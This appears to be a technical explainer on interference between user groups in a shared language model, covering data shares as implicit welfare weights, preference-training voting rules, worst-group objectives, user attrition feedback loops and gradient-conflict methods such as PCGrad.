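# Shared parameters and interference when one model serves users with conflicting preferences

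## What users share when they share one model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A company that offers one as a chatbot usually runs copies of a single network for all its users, who may number many millions. The network consists of numbers called parameters, often billions of them, which the computer combines with a numerical form of the input to calculate the output. All users share the same parameters, so only the input differs between them. Besides the user's question, the input may include a stored profile or earlier messages.

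Sharing one model is cheap, and it lets one person benefit from what the model learned from another person's data. But all users get the same parameters, so a developer who adjusts them to improve the model's Finnish also changes the model for Spanish speakers. The change may help Spanish speakers, hurt them or have no noticeable effect, depending on how training works and what the two groups need from the model.

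### How training changes the shared parameters

Training begins with examples, each pairing an input with the output the developer wants. It then lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the wanted one. For language models, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word or word fragment, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

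Ideally the loss would be low on every input the model will ever meet. Nobody has that collection, so developers minimize the average over the data they do have, a procedure known as empirical risk minimization. With $\theta$ for all the parameters together, $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example, the quantity to minimize is

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

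The standard method, which Ren (2025) sets out in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, is to take many small gradient steps. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a short distance the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. Chatting with a model does not by itself trigger such a step. The parameters change when the developer trains the model, and users' ratings or conversations matter at that point if they are in the training data.

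A training step on one example changes parameters that the model uses for every input. Ren works out how much one such step changes the model's prediction on some other example. To a close approximation, the change is the product of three factors. The first is the gap between the model's current prediction and the wanted output on the training example. The second is how similar the two inputs are within the network, which is large when the same parameters influence both outputs in similar ways. The third is a rescaling that depends on what the model already predicts for the other example. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a step on a picture of a "4" also raised the probability of the answer "4" for a similar-looking "9", but hardly changed the prediction for a "0".

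Language models show the same spill-over in stranger forms. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) added 1,320 mostly odd texts to the training of language models, one per experiment. One text associated the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also applied the word to human skin, sand and polluted water, the last described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Three presentations of a text were enough to produce such effects. The effect was much weaker, though still present, on prompts about unrelated themes such as countries or jobs.

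### Interference, positive transfer and the choice of baseline

A user group is a set of users who want the same behaviour from the model, such as speakers of one language or people who prefer short answers. Each group $u$ has its own loss, the average over that group's examples:

$$L_u(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i \in u} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

$L$ has a subscript and $\theta$ doesn't because Finnish speakers and Spanish speakers have different losses, but the developer has to pick one $\theta$ for both. Ordinary training picks it by minimizing a mixture of the groups' losses, in which groups with more data have more influence.

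To say that sharing has hurt a group, one needs something to compare with. The natural comparison is a model of the same size trained for that group alone. Writing $\theta_u$ for its parameters, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, use the relative difference

$$I_u = \frac{L_u(\theta_u) - L_u(\theta)}{L_u(\theta_u)}.$$

If the loss is 2.0 in the group's own model and 2.1 in the shared one, $I_u$ is −0.05. A negative value means the shared model serves the group worse, which is interference, or what much of the literature calls negative transfer. A positive value is positive transfer, meaning the group's loss is lower because the model also learned from other groups' data. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) criticizes researchers for often using these terms without defining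 them. A definition matters here because "the same size" does not specify what happens to the data.

Testing for interference in the plain sense means comparing a model trained only on one group's data with a shared model trained on that same data plus other groups' examples. A different comparison keeps the total amount of data the same, so each example from another group replaces one of the group's own. This mixes the harm from sharing with the harm from having fewer relevant examples, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

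In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) varied the share of English in the training data of 1.1-billion-parameter models that also learned 29 other languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens (word fragments), so that more English meant less of the other languages, the average loss on the other languages held steady until English made up about 40% of the data, and then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, even a 60% share of English did the other languages no harm. Whether English hurt the other languages therefore depended on whether it replaced their data or was added to it. The same ambiguity applies to comparisons between shared and separate models, though this study compared only mixtures and trained no separate model per language.

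Computing time raises a similar problem. In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer networks on each of 83 languages and on every pair of them. Sharing raised the loss in every case but one, in which Bosnian gained slightly from Croatian. But all the networks trained for 10,000 steps, so the two-language networks got about half as much training in each language, which may explain some of the increase in loss. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper on the speech recognizer Whisper, corrected for this difference, because English recognition received only 65% of the computation in joint training. After the correction, small joint models were still worse at English than English-only models, but the largest joint models were better.

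### Why a shared model can serve a group badly

Suppose two people paste in the same article and type the same request for a summary, but one wants 50 words and the other wants 250. They are indistinguishable users, because nothing in their inputs indicates which output each one wants. A model turns an input into one set of probabilities over possible answers, so identical inputs get identical probabilities no matter how many parameters the model has. The conflict still counts as interference, because a model trained only for the first person would write the short summaries that person wants. Interference alone therefore does not prove that a network is too small.

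*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but is absent from the model's training data. Training without this information can produce an answer that few people want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second reverses these values, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 4/3 across the types, while medium ones average 1. Yet direct preference optimization, a common way to train on people's choices between pairs of answers, favours medium summaries, because each choice records which answer a person preferred but little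 about how much it mattered to them.

Real users disagree about how long answers should be. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who had rated answers from 21 language models. Some of these people asked for shorter answers in their written comments, and others asked for longer ones. Those who asked for longer answers also gave length more weight in their ratings than those who asked for shorter ones, and such differences between people were stable.

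The direct remedy is to put the missing information into the input. Conditional training teaches one model to change its output according to a preference, profile or label in the input. In a simple version, Shaham and colleagues placed a marker before each sentence to tell their translation model which language to translate into. Without the marker, the model could not tell from an English sentence whether the user wanted Czech or Hindi. For chatbots, the condition may be a written instruction such as "answer in two sentences". The method requires data that include such conditions, and *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary preference data often lack them.

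Two users who write in different languages send inputs that are easy to tell apart, so a large enough network could serve each as if the other did not exist. Capacity, or how much a model of a given size can represent, becomes a constraint when serving one group better requires serving another worse. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a tiny network of 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard words in one to twelve languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect correction and 0 is no better than leaving the text alone, the network scored 0.384 on English when trained only on English and 0.088 when trained on all twelve languages.

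Holding the total amount of data fixed made the average decline steeper, so extra data does not make up for the crowding. A shortage of parameters may not be the only cause, because the limit on training steps was the same for one language as for twelve, which left less training for each of the twelve. Rahbar says the experiment cannot separate the effects of less training, too few parameters, and conflicts between the languages' needs.

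A network can also waste capacity by storing the same thing twice. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes small models trained on the same kind of text in several artificial encodings, with translations between the encodings mixed into the data. The models quickly learned to translate, but in most settings the final loss barely improved and the encodings kept competing for capacity. Two groups of users may therefore compete for capacity even where one piece of stored knowledge could in principle serve both.

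The remaining difficulty, too little training data, can arise even when users don't compete. A pharmacist may ask a perfectly clear question about a drug that appears in only a handful of training documents. The network may have room to spare, but it had too little to learn from. In Rahbar's experiment, the Spanish training set contained only about 550 words that needed correcting. Trained on Spanish alone, the network scored −0.847, meaning that it spoiled far more words than it repaired. Trained on all twelve languages, it scored −0.451 on Spanish. Sharing the network therefore helped Spanish, even though English lost most of its score, but the resulting tool was still useless for Spanish. Positive transfer means only that a group did better with sharing than without it, and the group may still be poorly served.

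One person often supplies too little feedback for a model to estimate their tastes well. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, the median participant had held only six conversations. Personal information improved predictions of people's later choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled tastes improved them by 1.11 points. This is why developers often group people with similar preferences and train for the group.

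In practice the causes overlap, and a high $L_u$ alone doesn't show which are responsible. Changing one thing at a time helps to separate them. If the loss falls once the input states what the user wants, the model had been unable to tell the users apart. If a bigger network brings the loss down to that of the group's own model, the shared model probably had too little capacity. If even the group's own model does badly and more examples fix it, there was too little data.

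### Trade-offs and rules for judging them

The two readers of the article also illustrate a trade-off between groups. Suppose each reader's loss is the square of the miss in length, counted in tens of words. A 50-word summary gives losses of 0 and 400, a 250-word summary gives 400 and 0, and a 150-word summary gives 100 to each. With the first reader's loss on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical, the lengths from 50 to 250 words trace a curve that falls from left to right and bends towards the point where both losses are zero. This curve is the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable outcomes in which no group can be served better without serving another worse. A 300-word summary is not on the frontier. Its losses are 625 and 25, and cutting it to 250 words would reduce both. No single length gives both readers zero loss, but the model can achieve this if each request states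 the length wanted.

Shaham and colleagues measured something close to such a curve in translation models. They varied a setting that gives languages with little data a larger part in training. In their smaller models, raising it mostly helped those languages at the expense of the ones with plenty of data, which is movement along a frontier. In their larger models, high values were often worse for both groups, so the models trained with those values were off the frontier. Training can also miss the frontier for subtler reasons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) recounts a proof that a model which scores answers can rank one answer above another even though everyone prefers the other. All the model's scores come from the same few parameters, so fitting the rest of the comparisons well can force the wrong order on that pair.

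Choosing a point on the frontier requires a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's welfare into one number, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes overall. If $U_u$ is the welfare of group $u$, one such rule is a weighted sum, $\sum_u w_u U_u$, where the weights $w_u$ set how much each group counts. Another is the worst-off rule, $\min_u U_u$, which counts only the welfare of the group that fares worst. Suppose three people want 50 words and one wants 250, and assume for convenience that lower loss means higher welfare, though this is disputable in general. A sum that weights each person equally picks 100 words. The worst-off rule picks 150, which quadruples the loss of the three and cuts the loss of the one by more than half.

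Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for the sum. People's choices between pairs of answers reveal the differences between a person's scores but not their level. Adding 10 to every score one person gives would change neither that person's choices nor a weighted sum's ranking of the answers, but it could change who counts as worst off. The worst-off rule therefore has no stable answer when these choices are the only data. This limit on the data gives no moral reason to prefer the sum. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person instead of one can, under mild conditions, reveal enough about the mix of preferences in a population to optimize for any chosen welfare function.

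## How the average training loss weights different users

Developers rarely choose a social welfare function before they train a model. Minimizing the average loss amounts to choosing one anyway, because an average over examples is also a weighted sum over the groups that the examples come from. If $n_u$ of the $n$ training examples belong to group $u$, sorting the examples by group gives

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \sum_{i \in u} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) = \sum_u \frac{n_u}{n}\, L_u(\theta) = \sum_u p_u L_u(\theta).$$

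Here $p_u = n_u/n$ is the group's data share, the fraction of the training data that comes from, or is meant for, that group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) similarly split the average loss over a whole population in *Representation Matters*, weighting each group's loss by its share of the population. A developer can also deliberately multiply a group's loss by some factor. The group's training weight is the total factor in front of $L_u$, whatever its origin.

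Suppose that loss measures lost welfare, so that $U_u = c - L_u$ for some constant $c$. Lowering $\sum_u p_u L_u$ then means raising $\sum_u p_u U_u$, a weighted utilitarian sum. Everyone counts equally if the data shares match the groups' shares of users, but often they don't. If Finnish speakers make up 2% of the users and 0.5% of the data, each of them counts a quarter as much as the average user.

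*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) makes a similar point about accuracy, the fraction of inputs for which a model predicts the right label. Maximizing accuracy maximizes total welfare if every user gains one unit from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one, and if all users have the same weight. The paper treats correct predictions as a scarce resource, and choosing a model means choosing who gets them. In one example, a school trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they receive extra help. Accuracy measures how many predictions are correct, but not which students benefit or how much passing matters to each of them.

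### What the average counts

The formula $\sum_u p_u L_u$ always holds as a matter of arithmetic, but inferring welfare from loss is much less secure. Raising the probability of the wanted word from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the usual language-model loss by 0.69, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 1, yet a user would hardly notice the first improvement. A wrong digit in a drug dose can also add the same loss as an odd adjective in a birthday poem. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, argues that machine learning has no clearly neutral way to convert loss into utility. Without a conversion that works for all groups, adding up their losses does not measure their total welfare.

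The average also gives more weight to users who supply more data. Suppose two users each send 100 requests, and one wants 50-token answers while the other wants 500-token answers. If training averages over tokens, the second user has ten times the weight of the first. When the data are choices between two answers, someone who compared 60 pairs has ten times the weight of someone who compared six. A developer can remove this imbalance by averaging within each person first and then across people, but this gives a lot of weight to the less active person's few comparisons and any noise in them.

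### One output for two groups

Even with the weights fixed, the form of the loss determines how much influence they give. Suppose group A, 80% of the users, wants the output 0, and group B, the other 20%, wants the output 1. The model cannot tell them apart and has to give everyone the same number $x$. With squared loss, training minimizes

$$0.8\,x^2 + 0.2\,(1-x)^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = 0.2$, the mean of what people want. A's loss is 0.04 and B's is 0.64. With absolute loss the quantity to minimize is $0.8\,|x| + 0.2\,|1-x|$. Between 0 and 1 this equals $0.2 + 0.6x$, so the best output is 0, the median. Group B gets nothing. It would still get nothing with 49% of the data, and it would get everything with 51%. If the developer gives both groups equal training weights under squared loss, the output is 0.5 and each group has a loss of 0.25.

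A language model gives probabilities instead of a single number. If $q$ is the probability it assigns to the answer "1", the average logarithmic loss is lowest at $q = 0.2$. A chatbot that samples its answers from these probabilities gives a member of group B the answer they want one time in five, while one that always picks the most likely answer never does. The way a developer turns probabilities into text is therefore also part of how users' preferences are aggregated.

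Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, treat choosing a loss as a problem of designing a voting rule. Conference reviewers score each paper on criteria such as novelty and also give an overall recommendation, but they disagree about how much each criterion should count. Noothigattu et al. use everyone's reviews to learn one function from criterion scores to recommendations. They consider a family of losses that first combine each reviewer's errors and then combine the results across reviewers, with a separate exponent for each step.

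The three researchers require that the result match the reviewers when they all agree, and that a paper with better recommendations never rank below one with worse ones. They also require that no reviewer can pull the result towards their own view by misreporting it. Only the plain sum of absolute errors satisfies all three conditions. The proof assumes that everyone reviews every paper and agrees on its criteria scores. On 9,197 real reviews from a 2017 conference, the papers this rule selected overlapped by 79.2% with the accepted ones.

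The two groups above show the effect of the condition on misreporting. Under squared loss, group B could claim to want 5, which would move the mean to exactly the 1 it really wants. Under absolute loss, neither exaggerating nor reporting honestly moves the result toward what group B wants.

### Training on people's choices

Much of a chatbot's final behaviour comes from training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Shirali and colleagues explain why direct preference optimization favoured medium-length summaries. With unlimited data it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician:

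$$\text{Borda}(y) = \Pr(\text{a random person prefers } y \text{ to a random alternative } y').$$

The result therefore depends on which alternatives the developer happened to collect. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user score three answers. The first type gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. Yet raising the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% makes the method rank the first answer above the second, even though no user's scores have changed. More data of the same kind would not correct this. Shirali and colleagues also estimated scores from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how alternatives are sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of these questions and the top choice for 136.

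No method can recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons alone. Linking each person's comparisons helps. Shirali and colleagues also tested a more demanding remedy, training on labels that all types of user agree on. They used Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and three simulated types of user who wanted answers of different lengths. When each training label came from a random type, the trained model agreed with the average score on 67.4% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 71.7%. The gain is modest, and the method requires asking every type about every pair, which few developers could afford with real people.

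Some developers instead replace the individual choices with the majority's choice before training. With an 80/20 split, this removes the minority's choices from the training data. Halpern and colleagues point out that it also changes the voting rule again, so the model learns to rank answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, known as the Copeland rule.

Even if the developer keeps every choice, later training can magnify the majority's lead. A reward model, which scores answers for use in further training, fits an 80/20 split by scoring the majority's answer $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher. In the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues set out, training multiplies the language model's odds of giving one answer rather than another by $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is the difference in score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the two answers start out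 equally likely, $\beta = 1$ gives odds of four to one, the same split as among the users, while $\beta = 10$ gives odds of about a million to one.

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tracked the reward margin during direct preference optimization. The reward margin is how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer in a pair and away from the rejected one. In two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, the margin rose on test pairs that reflected the most common belief. On pairs that reflected the rarest belief, it was negative and kept falling, so further training made the model serve that minority worse. When two people make opposite choices about the same pair, their effects on the parameters partly cancel, and the model shifts towards the more common choice. If the input gives no sign of who is asking, the average loss is lowest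 when the model favors the more common choice, so better optimization would not fix the problem.

Reinforcement learning adds another hidden weight. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes a batch of answers to one request and a scoring procedure gives each a reward. Training then subtracts the batch's mean reward from each reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, work out its average size when answers simply pass or fail. If a fraction $\rho$ of the answers pass, it is

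$$2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

This gives 0.6 for a user group whose answers pass either 10% or 90% of the time, and 1.0 for one whose answers pass 50% of the time. Groups that the model serves very well or very badly therefore contribute a weaker signal, whatever their size. As a result, both minorities and majorities lose out if their preferences are hard to satisfy.

Wang and colleagues propose normalizing rewards with the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's own group instead of the batch's. In their pass-or-fail example, the group's mean and standard deviation equal the batch's, so the signals stay at 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. The proposal changes the signals only when a batch differs from the group's history, for instance when every answer in the batch passes and ordinary GRPO provides no training signal.

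In a test on film choices with the language model Qwen3-8B, the new method raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters of users shrank only slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. A rival method that infers each user's hidden preferences reached 75.3% accuracy with a gap of 23.2 points. The experiment gives stronger evidence that using information about a user's cluster improves average accuracy than it does that GRPO had been suppressing minorities.

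### How much a group's data share matters

So far the data share has served only as a weight. It also determines how many examples the model has to learn from. Rolf and colleagues model a group's loss as

$$L_u \approx \sigma_u^2\, n_u^{-a} + \tau_u^2\, n^{-b} + \delta_u,$$

where the first term shrinks as the group supplies more data, the second shrinks as anyone does, and the third never shrinks. Under this model, the best data share for lowering the average loss over the whole population is proportional to $(\gamma_u \sigma_u^2)^{1/(a+1)}$, where $\gamma_u$ is the group's share of the population.

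If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, with equal $\sigma_u$ and $a = 1$, the average loss is lowest when the smaller group supplies a third of the data. The first extra examples from the smaller group teach the model more than further examples from the larger one, which makes up for the smaller group's lower weight in the average. Even a developer who cares only about the average should over-represent the minority in this case. With $a = 0.5$ the best share falls to about 28%, and most of the exponents that Rolf and colleagues estimated from real data were below 0.5.

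They also trained models on five datasets, including skin images, book ratings and census records, and varied the split between two groups while holding the total amount of data fixed. Across a wide middle range of splits, the average loss barely changed, although each group's loss could change considerably. A developer who monitors only the average could miss this. At extreme splits, the average loss rose too. In a task with animal and vehicle pictures, it rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% of the data.

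Multiplying a small group's loss by a larger factor helped most at such extremes, but it helped less than collecting a better mix of data, and it made results worse on the book ratings. The best mix is also hard to find. When Rolf and colleagues estimated it from small pilot samples of book ratings, one group's share ranged from almost none of the data to 82% across ten attempts for the largest planned dataset.

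For some groups, their share of the training data makes no difference to how well the model serves them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that had already learned a task, using datasets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training included none of them. Three common explanations failed to predict these differences. A larger share did not reliably help groups that had been rare in the original training data, groups the model had served badly, or groups with very uneven labels.

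A better predictor of how much data share matters was how differently the model represented the two groups, among examples with the same correct label. If it represents them almost identically, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by patients' gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the imaging procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points. The evidence that representing groups differently causes data share to matter more is weaker. When Alloula and colleagues forced a model to represent groups more alike, the effect of data share fell from 0.01 to 0.00 on their scale, but it was already small.

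All of these tasks have one right label for each input. Groups A and B, however, want different outputs even though the model can't distinguish them, so each group's share of the data determines the model's output. A small internal difference between groups is reassuring only if they also want the same answers to the same requests.

### When badly served users leave

Data shares can also change because of how well the model works. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a service that retrains its model on data from its current users. Speakers with a minority accent, for example, may give up on a speech recognizer that keeps misunderstanding them. Their data share then falls, the next model serves them worse, and more of them leave. With $\lambda_u^{(t)}$ for the expected number of users from group $u$ in round $t$,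 the model is

$$\lambda_u^{(t+1)} = \lambda_u^{(t)}\,\nu(L_u) + b_u,$$

where $\nu(L_u)$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and $b_u$ is the number of newcomers.

With squared loss, no newcomers and a retention rate of $\nu(L) = e^{-L}$, 96% of group A and 53% of group B remain after one round. B's share of users drops from 20% to 12%, and the retrained model outputs 0.12 instead of 0.2. After a second round, B's share is about 6%.

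This can happen even when the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues describe two groups of the same size, one wanting an output of −1 and the other an output of 1. Training with squared loss gives an output of 0, and both groups have the same loss. Under the same rule for leaving, this balance is unstable, because a small accidental difference in group size grows until the model serves only one group. The balance is even more fragile with absolute loss, because the output jumps to what the larger group wants as soon as the sizes differ. In a simulation that began with 1,000 users in each of two groups, one group had almost disappeared from the data after 500 rounds.

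These results depend on people leaving in proportion to their loss. Someone whose employer chose the chatbot, or who has no better alternative, may stay and be served badly, and newcomers slow the decline in a group's numbers. The feedback loop also requires the developer to retrain on data from current users. Where both conditions hold, the weight each group gets in training partly reflects how well earlier models served it, so a group's small share of the data is poor evidence that few of its members wanted the service.

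### Giving badly served groups more weight

The most direct alternative to minimizing the average loss is the worst-off rule, which minimizes the largest loss of any user, $\max_u L_u$. Researchers call this group distributionally robust optimization. For groups A and B under squared loss, the output is 0.5 and each group's loss is 0.25. B's loss falls from 0.64 to 0.25, while the average over all users rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

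Cousins describes a family of objectives that runs from the average to the worst group. He calls them malfare functions, because they measure total harm where a welfare function measures total benefit:

$$M_k = \Big(\sum_u p_u L_u^{\,k}\Big)^{1/k}, \qquad k \ge 1.$$

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $k$ grows it approaches the highest group loss. For finite $k > 1$, the weight on each group's gradient is proportional to $p_u L_u^{k-1}$, so groups with higher loss gain influence, but the other groups still count. The table shows the effect on groups A and B. It reports each group's loss as squared error so that the rows are comparable.

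| Training objective | Output | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average squared loss ($k = 1$) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Power mean of squared losses ($k = 2$) | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Worst group's squared loss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Cousins derives the family from standard axioms of welfare economics, including one that says evening out harm between groups, with the average unchanged, must never make the overall measure of harm worse. He adds two requirements that keep this measure in the same units and on the same scale as the losses. Working with harm directly avoids having to define a utility for each loss, which is difficult when a loss has no upper limit. But a loss of 2 must still mean the same harm in every group, and the axioms do not determine $k$, so someone has to decide how much extra loss for the majority is acceptable to reduce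 the loss of a minority.

Worst-group training can also work poorly in practice when a group's data is very noisy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, warns that the model may either fit the noise or leave that group's loss above the others'. In the second case, the objective keeps favouring a group that further training cannot help. Subtracting the loss that a separate model achieves on each group would reduce this problem, but would require training all those extra models.

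Worst-group training can also fail when a large network fits its training data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then near zero, so training has no worst group to improve, even if the model does badly on new examples from some groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that worst-group training failed for this reason until it was combined with strong limits on fitting, such as stopping early or penalizing large parameters. With these limits, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

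The method also needs a group label for every training example, which chatbot developers often lack. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid labels by minimizing the worst average loss over many reweighted versions of the data, which in effect gives more weight to examples with high loss. In a test of text autocompletion with paid online workers, this improved satisfaction among minority users. The developer still has to guess the size of the smallest group worth protecting. The range of reweightings training must cover grows as $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, where $\alpha$ is that group's share. This is 16 for a group of 20% and 361 for a group of 5%, so protecting small unknown groups means training for mixtures of users very unlike the real one.

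Worst-group training is closely related to averaging. Rolf and colleagues note that if the loss is convex in the parameters (roughly, it has a single valley), the worst-group solution also minimizes an average with some particular set of group weights. For groups A and B, those weights are equal. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so such weights may not exist for them.

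## How improving the model for one user can make it worse for another

Training updates the model in many small gradient steps. However a developer weights the user groups, a step that lowers the weighted average loss can still raise one group's loss.

### What one step does to each group

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of two user groups' losses, and let $g$ be the combined gradient that training follows. A small step of size $\eta$ along $-g$ changes group B's loss by about

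$$L_B(\theta - \eta g) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g \cdot g_B,$$

where the dot product $g \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. B's loss falls if the dot product is positive and rises if it is negative.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Lowering the first parameter helps A and hurts B, while the second parameter matters only to B. If A has a training weight of 0.8 and B has 0.2, the combined gradient is

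$$0.8\,(1, 0) + 0.2\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0.68, 0.16).$$

A's loss falls by $0.68\eta$ and B's rises by $0.28\eta$, so the weighted average still falls, by about $0.49\eta$. With equal weights, the combined gradient is $(0.2, 0.4)$ and both losses fall by $0.2\eta$.

In this example, B's loss falls only if B's training weight is above 0.375. A longer gradient for B lowers this threshold. If B's gradient were three times as long, as can happen when the model serves B much worse than A, B's loss would fall by $0.36\eta$ even with a weight of 0.2.

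*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. By this definition, A and B conflict under either set of weights, although the equally weighted step helps both. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead compares each gradient with the average gradient, which shows whether the next step would hurt that group. Counting conflicting pairs therefore overstates how often training harms someone.

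Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when one is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply, but they say that conflict does no damage on its own. The formula above treats each loss as having a constant slope. Where the loss curves upwards, a step helps the dominant group less than the formula predicts and hurts the other group more. Training can then oscillate across a narrow valley in the loss instead of moving along its floor.

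### Conflict during training and conflict at the end

A conflict in one step may disappear later. The gradients in the example could come from the losses

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8\,\theta_2 - 0.6\,\theta_1)^2$$

at the point $\theta = (1, 2)$. Both losses are 0.5 there, and both are zero at $(0, 0)$. If training takes small steps with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, B's loss first climbs to about 0.65 and then falls to zero. B ends up with everything it wanted, unless the developer stops training too early.

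The result is different for the indistinguishable users in the previous section, 80% of whom want the output 0 and 20% the output 1. Under squared loss, the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions at every output between 0 and 1, so training stops at 0.2, which neither group wants.

With fixed weights, training on two groups can settle only where

$$p_A\, g_A + p_B\, g_B = 0.$$

A point where some weighted average of the two groups' gradients is zero is called Pareto-stationary. At such a point, either both gradients are zero, or they point in exactly opposite directions and no small step can help one group without hurting the other. A developer can therefore tell whether a conflict has lasted by checking whether each group's own gradient is still far from zero when training ends. The angles between gradients earlier in training are weak evidence of whether the conflict lasted.

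In one widely used test, a network learned to fit its training data on every task despite any such conflicts. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, trained a network to recognize 40 attributes in photographs of faces. Minimizing the unweighted sum of the 40 losses quickly brought each attribute's training loss close to its lowest possible value. The remaining difficulty was doing well on new photographs.

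A trade-off between users can also appear in the training data but not on new text. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and Romanian, with 41 million French examples and only 610,000 Romanian ones. On the training data, models that did better on Romanian did worse on French, but on new text a mix of about 30% Romanian and 70% French was best for both languages. Giving Romanian more weight than that made the model fit the few Romanian examples too closely, so even Romanian speakers would have been worse off.

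### Methods that alter the gradient

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, have devised ways to change the combined gradient when tasks conflict. The calculations are the same if each task is a user group.

The method of Yu and colleagues is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". If $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative, it replaces A's gradient with

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B,$$

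which removes the part that would raise B's loss, and it treats B's gradient in the same way. In the example this gives $g_A' = (0.64, 0.48)$ and $g_B' = (0, 0.8)$. Combined with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, they lower A's loss by $0.51\eta$ and B's by $0.13\eta$. With more groups, the method goes through the pairs in random order.

PCGrad can stop too soon. If two gradients are exactly opposed, the projection removes both completely. For the two groups that want 0 and 1, the model would keep whatever output between 0 and 1 it started with, regardless of each group's size. Yu and colleagues reply that exact opposition is unlikely in practice, because each step uses a small random batch of examples.

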